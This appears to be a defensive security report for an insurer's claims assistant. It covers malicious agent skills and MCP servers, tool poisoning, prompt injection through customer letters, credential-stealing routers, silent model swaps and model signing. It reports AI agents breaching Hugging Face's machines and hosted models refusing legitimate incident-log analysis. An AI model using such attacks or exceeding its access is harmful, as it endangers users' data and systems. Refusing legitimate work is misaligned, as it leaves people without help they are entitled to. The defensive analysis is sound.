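The counts from Acronis and Antiy CERT differ by 609, and the two largest accounts make up 534 of that difference, so the companies were mostly counting the same attackers' work. Antiy CERT counted packages in ClawHub's historical records, including ones that moderators had already removed. Its count for each of the two accounts is also almost exactly double Acronis's, which would fit if most skills had two packages, such as an original and an update. This explanation is an inference from the ratio, and neither company has confirmed it.

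A team searching its computers for traces of the attack should use the longer list, but the lower total may be closer to the number of distinct skills. Nobody should add the totals together. SecurityWeek's figure of "close to 600" malicious skills and the figure in the title of Pogorelec (2026), *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, both refer to the Acronis count.

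### How common bad servers and skills are

For *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry in August and scanned the 14,353 whose code he could get. His scanner raised at least one serious warning for 11.1% of them. He checked 294 warnings by hand and judged only 56% correct. After adjusting for the error rate of each type of warning, he estimated that about 7.6% of the scanned servers had a serious weakness. Most of these servers accepted network connections too freely, for example without a password, which is careless but not malicious.

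Kraishan's scanner found no hidden instructions in any server's tool descriptions. An earlier study of 1,899 open-source servers, cited in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), reported this attack, known as tool poisoning, in 5.5% of them. At that rate, Kraishan would have found about 790 cases. The two studies used different scanners and collections, and he suspects that differences in scanner accuracy explain part of the disagreement among published figures. Blatant tool poisoning is probably rare in the public registry, but his method would miss disguised instructions.

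Live tests give firmer evidence about individual servers. *Exposed by Design* (2026) tested 414 publicly reachable servers, and 68 of the vulnerabilities it found received public identifiers. Searching existing vulnerability lists is less reliable. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) kept only 24 of 119 CVE records after checking them, partly because "MCP" also stands for other things.

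For skills, Liu and colleagues made the most careful count. They collected 98,380 from two community sites in January 2026, not including ClawHub, and searched them for suspicious patterns. This left 4,287 candidates, which they ran in isolated containers with fake passwords as bait. Two researchers reviewed the 762 that did something suspicious and confirmed 157 as malicious:

157 ÷ 98,380 ≈ 0.16%

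The sites removed all 157. Liu and colleagues treat 157 as a minimum because each test lasted only 60 seconds. When they rechecked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% proved to be attacks they had missed, which suggests about 78 more in total. Another 93.2% contained triggers that had not activated. If most of those triggers were malicious, the true rate could approach 4%.

Koi's count gives a much higher rate for ClawHub, about 12%, because attackers uploaded many malicious skills to a small marketplace within days. By April, Tencent's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026) put ClawHub's size at nearly 50,000 skills, of which the same 341 would have been 0.7%. A few attackers also dominate these samples. One accounted for 54% of the malicious skills that Liu and colleagues confirmed, so the rate can change sharply when a single campaign starts or ends.

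### Registry vetting or limits on permissions

After the attacks, ClawHub began to scan every skill with VirusTotal, a malware-checking service. According to The Decoder's *Malicious skills turn AI agent OpenClaw into a malware delivery system*, ClawHub blocks skills that VirusTotal flags as malicious and repeats the scan daily. A safeguard at a registry protects all its users, including those who would never read a skill's code. Many of the first attacks were crude enough for a simple check to catch.

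Scanners are worse at detecting new attacks. In *MalSkillBench* (2026), VirusTotal detected 87.9% of 703 malicious skills that attackers had published, but only 21.6% of a larger set made up mostly of examples the researchers had generated. It wrongly flagged four of 4,000 harmless skills. The 703 published skills came largely from two accounts and used the same false-setup trick, so the higher detection rate may mainly reflect how well VirusTotal already covered those campaigns. The lower rate is a better guide to new attacks if the generated examples resemble them.

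Attackers have also evaded vetting. In February they posted malicious commands as troubleshooting tips in the comments under popular, legitimate skills. Help Net Security's *Fake troubleshooting tip on ClawHub leads to infostealer infection* (2026) notes that the scanner did not examine comments. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied skills and added malicious code later. In November, ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reported that one malicious skill was still on the site skills.sh with three independent security audits marked "PASS".

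Limits on permissions do not depend on recognising an attack, so they also help when an honest tool has a flaw or the model follows a planted instruction. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) separates a skill's intent from its authority, because a skill with no malicious intent can still be dangerous if it has too much authority. That authority is growing. A study of 177,436 tools, cited in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), found that tools that change something in the outside world rose from 27% to 65% of use between November 2024 and February 2026.

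However, ordinary permission limits would not have stopped the best-known attacks. The fake Postmark server needed permission to send email to do its job, and it misused that permission. On ClawHub, many victims ran the malware themselves, outside any limits on the agent. None of these studies measured how much damage narrower permissions would have prevented, so the case for them rests mostly on reasoning about how tools work.

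Registry vetting probably protects someone choosing among thousands of public skills better than narrow permissions do, because most known attacks repeat a few simple tricks. The insurer has only one email tool and can examine it thoroughly. Its larger risks are a later change to the tool and hostile text in a customer's message, and narrow permissions still limit the damage from both.

### Approving the email tool

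The approval procedure covers need, publisher, code, description, permissions, credentials, a fixed version and alerts about changes, in that order. Suppose the insurer's current server is a public package that can read, search, send and delete all mail in the claims mailbox.

The team first writes down what the assistant needs. The assistant has to ask customers for missing paperwork, but it already receives their claims through the claims system, so it has no reason to read or search the mailbox. The team then identifies the publisher by following the link to the package from the mail provider's website, rather than searching npm for the provider's name, which is how people found the fake Postmark server. Popularity is little help, as Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and its number of warnings.

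A programmer reads the email tool server's code, compares the package with the public source and lists every outside address the server contacts. The team also sends test messages and checks the mail provider's log for recipients that nobody requested. Someone prints the tool list exactly as the model receives it, including the notes on each input, and checks the descriptions. Any mention of other tools, secrecy or files unrelated to email is a reason to reject the server.

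Permissions make the largest difference. The table compares the current server with one that can only create drafts, which a staff member then sends.

| Event | Server that reads and sends all mail | Server that only creates drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Its code adds a hidden recipient | The recipient gets every email | Staff can see the extra address before sending |
| A customer's letter tells the model to forward other people's claims | The model can find the emails and send them | The model can't search the mailbox, and staff can delete the draft |
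| A thief steals the credential | The thief can read customers' mail and write as the insurer | The thief can create false drafts |
| The model chooses the wrong address | The email goes out | Staff can correct it |
| Staff time for 200 emails a day, at 20 seconds each | None | About 67 minutes |

Mail services do not always offer such a narrow permission. Gmail's permission for managing drafts also allows sending, and Microsoft's permission for creating them also allows reading the mailbox. The insurer could write a small program that holds the real credential and accepts only requests to create a draft for a particular claim. The program would take the customer's address from the claim record, so neither the model nor the tool server could choose the recipient. If 67 minutes a day is too much, the program could send a fixed request for paperwork automatically and leave only unusual messages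 for staff.

Even a draft-only server could send the text it receives to an attacker over the internet. The team should therefore allow the tool server to contact only the small program, and allow that program to contact only the claims system and the mail provider. The model never needs access to the credential, which should belong to a separate mailbox with no old mail in it. The team should be able to cancel the credential without disrupting anything else.

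For the fixed version, the insurer runs its own copy of the server and pins it by hash. If a supplier runs the server, its code can change at any time. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one version in Kraishan's census, 370 had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. He expects most of these moves were routine, but MCP does not notify existing users of them. The registry does not record tool descriptions either, so users cannot check there whether one has changed.

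The insurer can set up its own alert by saving the approved tool list and server address and having the application compare them with the current ones at every connection. The insurer should also compare the recipients in the mail log with the addresses in the claim records, since a server can start copying emails without changing its description. If anything differs, the application turns the tool off and notifies a named employee, and staff write the emails themselves until someone reviews the change.

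## Relying on hosted models and cloud platforms

When its rented GPUs are busy, the insurer's assistant sends claims to a model hosted by another company. The insurer can't run the earlier file checks on that model because it never receives the weights, the chat template or the software that runs them.

A team using a hosted model can see the answers, any tool calls, the reported model name and token count, and the bill. The service supplies the name and the count, so neither proves which model ran. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *What the Middleman Delivers* that a company reselling access to models could store conversations, misuse the keys it holds or run software that an attacker can exploit, and tests of its answers would not show it. The model's own provider could have the same problems, and tests of the answers would not show them either.

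Using a provider's computers also moves some of the security work to the provider. The table shows how that work is usually divided, though a contract can change this.

| Duty | Hosted model | Open-weight model on rented GPUs | Open-weight model on the insurer's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing and testing the weights | Provider | Insurer | Insurer |
| Updating the software that runs the model | Provider | Insurer | Insurer |
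| Updating the host machine and its drivers | Provider | Rental firm, or the insurer if it rents the whole machine | Insurer |
| Separating customers who share hardware | Provider | Rental firm | Nobody, as there are no other customers |
| Deciding which claims data to send | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |
| Checking the draft decisions | Insurer | Insurer | Insurer |

### A different model under the same name

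A provider can change a hosted model without renaming it. It may install a safety update, edit the hidden instructions that precede each request, or save money by serving a quantized copy. Changes can also be accidental. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites faults at Anthropic in 2025 that made Claude's answers worse. Nobody detected them for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

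In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how often hosted models change by sending a very short prompt to 189 endpoints (the addresses where providers offer models) every hour for more than four months. They recorded log probabilities, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens. These scores shift after even slight changes to the weights. At six of the ten providers, they found between 0.8 and 2.2 likely changes per endpoint per year. New hardware or software can also shift the scores, so some of these changes may not have involved the weights. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices, but only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a large routing service, returned log probabilities.

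*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether customers could detect a provider that deliberately served a cheaper model than the one they paid for. It focused on quantized copies, which behave much like the original. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) later introduced a cheaper test, which prompts a model for a random number or colour. Each model favours certain options, and the pattern of its choices works as a fingerprint.

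| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying the writing style | A different model, with about 98% accuracy in earlier research | Quantized copies, where accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing |
| Asking the model what it is | Usually its family and developer | Its size and precision; a hidden instruction can also change the answer |
| Running benchmarks | A clear loss of ability | Quantized copies: Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on one benchmark and its copy 77.8% |
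| Comparing many written answers statistically | Some quantized copies of large models | Most quantized copies of small models, and a large model's copy that supplies only 20% of the answers |
| Comparing log probabilities | Quantization and small updates | Anything at a provider that doesn't return them |
| Fingerprinting random choices (Miao and colleagues) | Nearly all swaps between 16 models, using 250 requests | Possibly a copy of the same model at lower precision |

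Miao and colleagues tried all 240 ways of replacing one of their 16 models with another. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time and cost between 0.3 and 4.8 US cents per audit. These swaps were between distinct models, whereas Cai and colleagues mostly looked for altered copies of one model, so the results are not directly comparable with those from 2025, which look much worse.

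Both studies warn that a dishonest provider could recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. A stronger check would use a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that can produce signed evidence of the software and weights it has loaded. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter model this way with 64 simultaneous requests, it produced only about 3% fewer tokens per second. However, customers can use this check only if the provider offers it.

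### Routers that can read and change requests

Some companies resell access to many providers' models through a single service, called a router or relay. The insurer runs its own gateway, which does a similar job. With an outside router, the customer sends a request using a key for the router. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how the router then chooses one of its own provider accounts, attaches that account's key, forwards the request and returns the answer. Encryption protects the connections on either side of the router, but the router can read and alter every request and answer.

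Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 28 paid routers bought from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. One paid router (3.6%) and eight free ones (2%) inserted malicious code into answers. Two routers used triggers to evade detection, so a few clean answers would not have shown they were safe. Another 17 accessed Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one stole cryptocurrency using a planted key. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports 18 routers that abused credentials, apparently counting the one that stole cryptocurrency with the 17.

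A router can also expose its customers by accident. Liu and colleagues set up poorly protected decoys, which carried 2 billion tokens of other people's traffic. This traffic included 440 sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of the sessions, the agent was already set to act without asking for approval. Anyone who controlled such a decoy could have sent those agents harmful commands.

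Wu and colleagues found no inserted attacks in 3,332 answers from 20 routers. Their sample was different, consisting mainly of services with public prices that accepted credit cards or PayPal. They also sent isolated requests, which might not trigger an attack that starts only when credentials appear or a session runs long. However, four routers returned tool calls after the customer had turned tools off. Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for the same request, and at least one charged for the extra tokens.

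The cheaper routers looked less reliable. Seven of the ten that charged less than official prices gave answers measurably different from the official model's, compared with two of the other ten. With so few routers, a gap that large could arise by chance about 7% of the time. Wu and colleagues also retested 35 combinations of router and model 11 to 18 days later, and seven got a different verdict.

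Some users choose a router because the official service is unavailable in their country. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 such services, which researchers had used for 187 academic papers. They tested 24 endpoints at three of the services, and 11 failed a check of the model's identity. On medical exam questions, one Gemini model answered about 84% correctly through Google's service but about 37% through the three resellers. They excluded established cloud platforms and routers that disclose where they send requests, so their figures don't cover those services.

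The insurer has no reason to accept these risks. Claims contain medical and financial details, and the insurer can buy access directly from the model's developer or through a cloud platform that the developer names as an official channel. It should still guard against harmful answers. One defence that Liu and colleagues tested blocks every action that a policy doesn't explicitly allow. The claims assistant's policy could allow the hosted model only to write a draft.

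### Separation on shared hardware

The insurer's rented GPUs may be in a machine that also serves other customers. Rental firms often keep customers apart with containers, which share the host machine's operating system. A flaw in the software that manages containers can let one customer reach another's data.

Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes CVE-2025-23266, a flaw in the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which gives containers access to GPUs. Part of the toolkit ran with full control of the host machine but trusted settings from the container, so a malicious container could take over the host. On shared hardware, the attacker could then read or alter other customers' data and models. The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. It affects all versions of the toolkit before the repaired one, according to NVIDIA's advisory, quoted by The Hacker News (2025).

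The operator had to fix the host, because the danger came from other people's containers and a customer could not remove it by rebuilding its own. This meant installing version 1.17.8 of the toolkit or, if an immediate update wasn't possible, turning off the affected feature. Operators who managed GPUs with NVIDIA's GPU Operator had to update that too. Wiz lists version 25.3.1 as vulnerable, but PT Security's vulnerability database entry *PT-2025-29902* (2025) lists it as the fixed version. When sources disagree, operators should check NVIDIA's own bulletin.

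Wiz's researchers reported the flaw on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its bulletin 59 days later. CISA's 18 July assessment, included in MITRE's record of the flaw, lists no known exploitation. That is reassuring, although an attack on a rental firm's host might leave few signs visible to customers.

Wiz advises against relying on containers alone to separate customers and recommends adding a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine for each customer. This could have limited the damage even before anyone knew about the flaw. The insurer can ask its rental firm what separates customers and how quickly it installed this update. The insurer can also remove the risk from other customers by paying for a machine it doesn't share, but the firm's administrators would still have access.

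### Breaches of a provider or its suppliers

A provider has its own suppliers, and its customers rarely choose or even know them. In November 2025, attackers stole data about OpenAI's customers from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyze activity on its website for developers. According to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025), the attackers got in through a fraudulent text message.

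According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the attackers may have taken data including names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. The attackers did not get conversations, requests to models, passwords or access keys. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. It first said the breach affected users of its developer service, then clarified in December that it also affected some ChatGPT users.

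The stolen details were most useful for deception. Someone who knows the name, email address and account number of an insurer's developer can write a convincing message that appears to come from OpenAI. According to OpenAI, Mixpanel discovered the breach on 9 November. But Mixpanel didn't share the stolen dataset with OpenAI until 25 November, and OpenAI made the breach public the next day. Customers could therefore have received such messages for up to 17 days before being warned.

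In the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a malicious dataset ran code on one of the hub's own processing machines, so no user had to download it. Elastic, a security company, cites a later timeline in which the attackers first read files on the machine and then ran code there. The attackers were AI agents, and OpenAI later found that they were probably its own.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company was still checking whether they had taken partner or customer data. It found no evidence that they had altered public models, datasets or applications, and it verified that its container images and published software packages were clean. It closed the route the intruders had used, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and advised users to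 replace their access tokens.

Finding no evidence of tampering is weaker assurance than checking every file, especially within days of an attack. Anyone who had recorded a model's hash before July could check that model independently. The insurer's pinned copy on its own servers would have been unaffected in any case. A customer of a hosted model has no equivalent check after a breach at its provider.

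### Hosting or running the model oneself

Running an open-weight model lets the insurer choose when the model changes, and running it on the insurer's own machines keeps the claims under its control. During Hugging Face's investigation, hosted models refused to analyse the attack logs because their safety rules could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company instead used an open-weight model on its own machines, which also kept the credentials in those logs from reaching another company.

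But the insurer then has to test the weights and maintain the software itself, and may do so less well than a large provider. Attackers look for such systems. *InferD* (2026) describes decoy AI servers, one of which imitated the gateway LiteLLM. That decoy received requests containing a program designed to collect cloud credentials and send them back in the server's ordinary replies. A monitor that checked only for unusual outgoing connections would have missed the theft.

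Hosting removes much of that work and the danger of opening a malicious model file. But the insurer has to trust answers from a system it can't inspect and send customers' data to another company. The provider may have tested its weights thoroughly, but the insurer can't repeat most of the tests.

The insurer has both sets of risks because it runs one model itself and falls back on a hosted one. A draft decision can usually wait an hour, so the insurer could queue claims when its GPUs are busy. It could then keep the hosted model for long outages and remove names and policy numbers before sending anything. This would make the assistant slower on busy days, but far fewer claims would leave the insurer's systems.

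### What to ask a provider

The team should put its questions in writing before it signs a contract and keep the answers with the inventory. A small customer may be unable to negotiate, but it can still compare providers' standard terms.

| Subject | Question | A useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Version guarantees | What can change while the model's name stays the same? | A dated version, a list of permitted changes, and several months' notice before withdrawal |
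| Data use | Who can read our claims, how long do you keep them, and do you train on them? | No training on them, a deletion period, and limits on staff access, all in the contract |
| Suppliers | Which other companies receive our claims or account details? | A current list that includes analytics and support companies, with notice of additions |
| Incident notice | How soon will you tell us about a breach at your company or at a supplier? | A deadline in hours or days, with a duty on suppliers to report promptly as well |
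| Audit evidence | What has an independent auditor tested, and when? | A recent report that covers this particular service and how it separates customers |

The team should check what the provider's documents cover. An audit of the provider's offices and payroll system, for example, gives no information about its GPUs. A provider that promises not to change the weights can still add new hidden instructions, which could alter claims decisions just as much. If a cloud platform supplies an open-weight model from its catalogue, the team should also ask which exact files the platform uses, because someone else may have taken over the original publisher's account name.

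The team can ask the GPU rental firm the same questions, and also how quickly it repairs its host machines. If a provider won't answer, the team can record that as an unknown and limit what it sends to that provider.

### Fixed test prompts and an alarm threshold

A contract can't detect a broken promise, so the insurer also needs to test the hosted model regularly. It can adapt the method of Miao and colleagues by comparing the model with its own earlier answers:

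1. On the day it approves the model, the team sends five random-choice prompts 1,000 times each and records how often each answer appears.
2. Every day, it sends the same prompts 50 times each, with the same settings.
3. For each prompt, a chi-squared test compares the new answers with the saved ones. It gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if nothing has changed.
4. The team combines the five p-values into one and treats a result of 0.05 or less as a warning.

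Step 4 has to preserve strong evidence from a single prompt. Suppose four prompts each have a p-value of 0.5 and the fifth has 0.002. Their average is about 0.4, which would hide the change. Miao and colleagues instead convert each p-value to tan(π × (0.5 − p)), which is 0 for the first four and about 159 for the fifth. They average these numbers and convert the result back:

(0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 159) ÷ 5 ≈ 31.8

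0.5 − arctan(31.8) ÷ π ≈ 0.01

The result is below 0.05, so the test gives a warning. But a threshold of 0.05 also means that about one test in twenty will give a warning when nothing has changed, or about 18 a year with daily testing. The team can therefore repeat the test after each warning and raise an alarm only if the second result is also 0.05 or less. If the two results are independent, the expected number of false alarms is:

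0.05 × 0.05 × 365 ≈ 0.9 a year

The model's random choices can show that something has changed, but not whether its claims decisions have changed too. In the experiments, adding a harmless instruction or slightly changing the settings made some unchanged models fail the test. The team therefore needs a second test set of 200 invented claims covering the main policies and including difficult cases. A dishonest service would also find these claims harder to recognise than requests to pick a colour, because they look like ordinary work.

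Suppose that, in repeated runs on the approved model, an average of four decisions out of 200 differ from the usual ones. If these differences occur independently, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of larger numbers:

| Decisions that differ | Chance in one run if the model has not changed |
|---|---|
| 8 or more | 5.1% |
| 10 or more | 0.8% |
| 12 or more | 0.09% |

With an alarm threshold of 12, daily testing would produce about one false alarm every three years. A single run would detect a change that raised the average to 16 about 87% of the time, but one that raised it only to 8 about 11% of the time. Two weeks of daily runs would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the smaller change. The team should calculate its own threshold, since a model that varies more from run to run needs a higher one.

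Neither set will reveal a backdoor unless it happens to contain the trigger. After an alarm on either set, the assistant stops sending claims to the hosted model and puts them in the queue. The team asks the provider what changed, reads the decisions that differ and repeats its full approval tests. It saves a new baseline only if the model passes, because otherwise the next day's test would compare a faulty model with itself.

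## Recording and verifying where components came from

The insurer can check a hosted model only through its answers, but the team can compare a component that arrives as a file with a record of where it came from. A supplier who calls a component "verified" could mean any of four things, so the team should ask which. The table uses the insurer's own fine-tuned model as the example.

| Question | Tool | What a good result establishes | What remains open |
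|---|---|---|---|
| Is this the same file? | Hash | The GPU servers hold the weights that the team tested | Who made them |
| Who approved it? | Signature | The insurer's release account signed them | Whether the signer knew what was in them |
| How was it made? | Build attestation | A particular training job produced them from this base model and these 20,000 examples | Whether the base model and examples were sound |
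| What else does it contain? | Bill of materials | The components and their versions, as far as the author knows | Whether any of them is safe |

A build attestation is a signed statement from the system that built a file, recording the source and the builder. In a GitHub issue, the developer ralphbean notes that signatures, build attestations and bills of materials can all use the same format, so one program could check all three. The issue also raises the question of whether a model's signature should cover the other records. If it doesn't, someone could swap the bill of materials without invalidating the signature.

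### Signing a model, step by step

In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) settled on a common format for model signatures, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe. With the signing system Sigstore, the process works like this:

1. The signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, including the configuration, tokenizer and chat template.
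2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key and saves the signature as a separate file, so the model itself does not change.
4. It records the signature in a public log.
5. Before loading the model, the user's program hashes the files again, compares them with the manifest, and checks that the expected person or organisation signed it.

The check in step 5 covers the small text files that integrity checks often ignore. For example, changing one character of the chat template changes its hash, and the check fails.

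The format also accepts a company's own certificates or a plain key, and neither requires an entry in a public log. A thief who steals a long-lived key can keep signing until somebody notices. Sigstore avoids this by issuing a certificate that is tied to the signer's login and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The log entry lets users check the signature after the certificate has expired. If a rogue insider releases a model in the company's name, the log makes the release visible but doesn't block it, so someone at the company has to watch for unexpected signatures. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* nonetheless presents the log as a way to prevent such releases.

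Google (2025) recommends signing a model during training and checking the signature whenever someone later uploads the model, chooses it for an application or trains it further. The assurance this provides depends on the training machines being uncompromised. The insurer can follow this advice for its own fine-tuned weights by signing them as soon as training ends and checking the signature whenever a GPU server starts. It would do both the signing and the checking itself, so it doesn't have to wait for any supplier to adopt signing.

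### Who signs models, and who checks

NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog, and NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* describes using the same format to sign whole folders of agent instructions and scripts. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore but calls the feature experimental. According to HiddenLayer, Google was building a prototype for its model hub Kaggle when the format came out. Signing was rare on Hugging Face in the research mentioned earlier, so a builder who accepted only signed models would have few to choose from.

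Nobody appears to have published figures on how many people check the signatures on models they download. The closest measurement is of AI coding assistants. In *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) had three models install six research software projects in 1,920 trials. Some copies of the projects came with a valid signature, build attestation or bill of materials, and some with a signature or attestation from the wrong issuer. The assistants opened one of these records before installing in only nine trials and never ran a command to verify one, so a forged signature worked as well as a genuine one.

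In 384 of those trials, the project had no added record to open. Leaving them out barely changes the result:

9 ÷ (1,920 − 384) ≈ 0.6%

Most of the nine trials involved the same project, so even this low rate may not apply elsewhere. People choosing a model for a regulated company may well be more careful than an assistant told to install something. But checking by hand takes effort. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* has the user identify the right version of the model, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate separately, and then run a command. The certificate comes from NVIDIA's website, so anyone who took over that site could supply a false one. A team can reduce this risk by keeping the first certificate it receives and investigating any change.

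Shan concludes that verification has to be built into the program that runs the assistant, because neither a more expensive model nor an approval step resulted in it. The insurer can similarly put the check in its download and start-up scripts, so that it runs whether a person or an AI assistant starts the job.

### When an account name changes hands

To check a signature, the user needs to know who the signer should be. Many programs skip this check and request a model from Hugging Face by its account name and model name. In 2025, Unit 42 found that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same account name. The new owner could then upload a different model under the old model's name, and programs that requested the original would download the replacement.

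When a developer deletes its account, users get some warning because the model disappears and their programs fail until someone takes the name. They may get no warning when a developer moves its models to a new account, for example after a merger, because Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address. If the developer later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the attacker's model takes priority over the redirect, and users' programs keep working but load the attacker's model.

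The catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry had the same problem, since both offered models whose publishers no longer existed on Hugging Face. Unit 42 registered abandoned publisher names from each catalogue and uploaded models under them that opened a connection back to its researchers. When the researchers deployed these models through the two platforms, they gained access to the environments running them. Google's environment was a container with limited reach, but on Microsoft's platform the researchers obtained the permissions of the customer's endpoint.

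Google's catalogue displayed a green check mark beside such models to show that Google had verified they would run on Vertex AI, but a customer could easily have taken it as a judgement about the publisher. After Unit 42 reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose publishers had disappeared and blocking deployment of those models. Unit 42 also found thousands of public code projects that referred to names an attacker could claim.

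Because the insurer fixed the commit hash, its program will stop if it reaches an attacker's repository and can't find that commit, instead of loading something else. Unit 42 also recommends searching code for model names, including in comments and default settings, since a developer may copy a name from a comment without fixing the version. A signature would also help if the team had recorded the original signer's identity. If the team took the identity from the current page, the attacker's signature would pass.

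### A valid signature on a malicious component

A signature shows who released a component but doesn't show that the component is safe. Attackers used stolen credentials to publish LiteLLM releases, and the attackers who imitated OpenAI's repository could have signed their copy under their own account name. A developer can also unknowingly sign a poisoned model.

Supporters of signing can answer that it still narrows the search for a culprit. If an unsigned model turns out to be malicious, anyone with access to the publisher's account, the hub's servers, a mirror or the insurer's own disks could have altered it. If the model has a valid signature, investigators can concentrate on people who could use the signing identity or alter the model before it was signed.

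Signing also speeds up a recall. Suppose a developer learns that someone misused its signing identity between 2 and 5 March. The public log lists everything signed under that identity on those days, and a customer can compare the list with its own records in minutes. Sigstore's developers hope to automate much of this work.

This is a good argument for signing, but it depends on somebody discovering the problem. People often discover password-stealing malware within hours or days, but a backdoor that rejects a few insurance claims might stay hidden for years, and the log would be no help until someone found it. The insurer should therefore stop if a signature is missing or invalid, and still run the tests if it is valid.

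### Recording how a file was made

The SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) framework grades build attestations. Level 1 requires the supplier to provide a record of how it built the software. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to produce and sign that record. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from influencing one another and to keep the signing key away from the build steps, so that a compromised step cannot forge the record.

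For a trained model, an attestation could list the hashes of the base weights, datasets and training code. Few outsiders could repeat the training to check the attestation, so most would have to trust the builder's system. The insurer can still produce an attestation for its own fine-tuning, which would let a later investigator trace which batch of examples went into which weights.

Conversions are easier to repeat, at least in principle. Developers usually sign the full-precision weights, but many people run a quantized copy that someone else made, often as a GGUF file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories to see whether each published enough information for an outsider to reproduce the file byte for byte. None did, because none recorded the necessary compiler and processor settings.

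That result reflects missing records more than any technical barrier. The format has no field for those settings, and the original weights were available for 148 of the repositories. For four repositories, the researchers supplied the missing compiler setting for rounding and, for some models, the missing precision of each part. They then reproduced seven of eight quantized files exactly on ordinary PC processors. One compiler setting also produced identical files on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

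Someone who tampers with a model while converting it can still sign the result. Repeating the conversion exposes that tampering, but it doesn't expose weights designed to misbehave once quantized, because an honest conversion produces the same bad file. If the insurer makes its own GGUF file, as recommended earlier, it should record the version of the conversion program, the compiler settings and the hashes of all the inputs.

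### Bills of materials for AI

Most bills of materials use one of two formats, CycloneDX or SPDX. Both began with ordinary software and later added support for AI. In CycloneDX, a model is a type of component and can have a model card describing its training data, limitations and intended use. Online services go in a separate list, which suits hosted models. SPDX version 3 has record types for models and datasets, which can be linked by relationships such as "trained on". Either format would work for the insurer, which should choose the one its existing scanners can read.

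A file can be valid in these formats and still contain very little. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan and colleagues generated about 97,500 bills of materials from Hugging Face models. The fields that CycloneDX requires were consistently present, but information about intended use, technical limitations and safety risks was often missing. A generator can only copy what the uploader provided. Jewitt and colleagues examined 1.92 million models and found a declared training dataset for 7.1% and a declared base model for 29.6%. The second figure understates how complete the records are, because a model trained from scratch has no base model to declare.

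In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a list of what a bill of materials for AI should contain. It has 50 elements in seven groups, covering the document itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance. The working group considered including an AI system's level of autonomy, but left it out. A bill that followed the list exactly might therefore omit that the insurer's assistant emails customers without approval, so the team should add it.

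### A short bill for the claims assistant

The table summarizes a bill of materials for the assistant as the team first found it, before the team considers dropping the adapter or the gateway.

| Field | Base model | Adapter | Fine-tuning data | Gateway | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Model developer | Hub account; real name unknown | Contractor and own staff | Open-source project | Model company |
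| Version | Hub commit | Hub commit | Date of saved copy | Release number | Dated model name |
| Hash | Recorded at testing | Recorded at testing | One for each batch | Hash of container image | Unknown; no file received |
| Made from | Most pretraining sources unknown | Base model known; training data unknown | Claims and replies; which replies a model drafted is unknown | Libraries found in the image | Unknown |
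| How it was made | Developer's description only | Unknown | Own records; contractor's account | Build attestation, if published | Unknown |
| Licence or terms | Model licence | Stated on hub page; rights to the data unknown | Contract | Open-source licence | Service agreement |

Most of the unknowns concern what a component was made from and how it was made. Version numbers and hashes are easier to obtain because the insurer can read or calculate them itself, except for the hosted model. Among the components the insurer holds as files, the adapter has the most unknowns, which is consistent with the earlier decision to decline it.

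In its *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), CISA asks SBOM authors to distinguish information they don't know from information they are withholding. For the hosted model, the insurer can write "unknown" and add that the provider declined to answer, so that later readers know the insurer asked.

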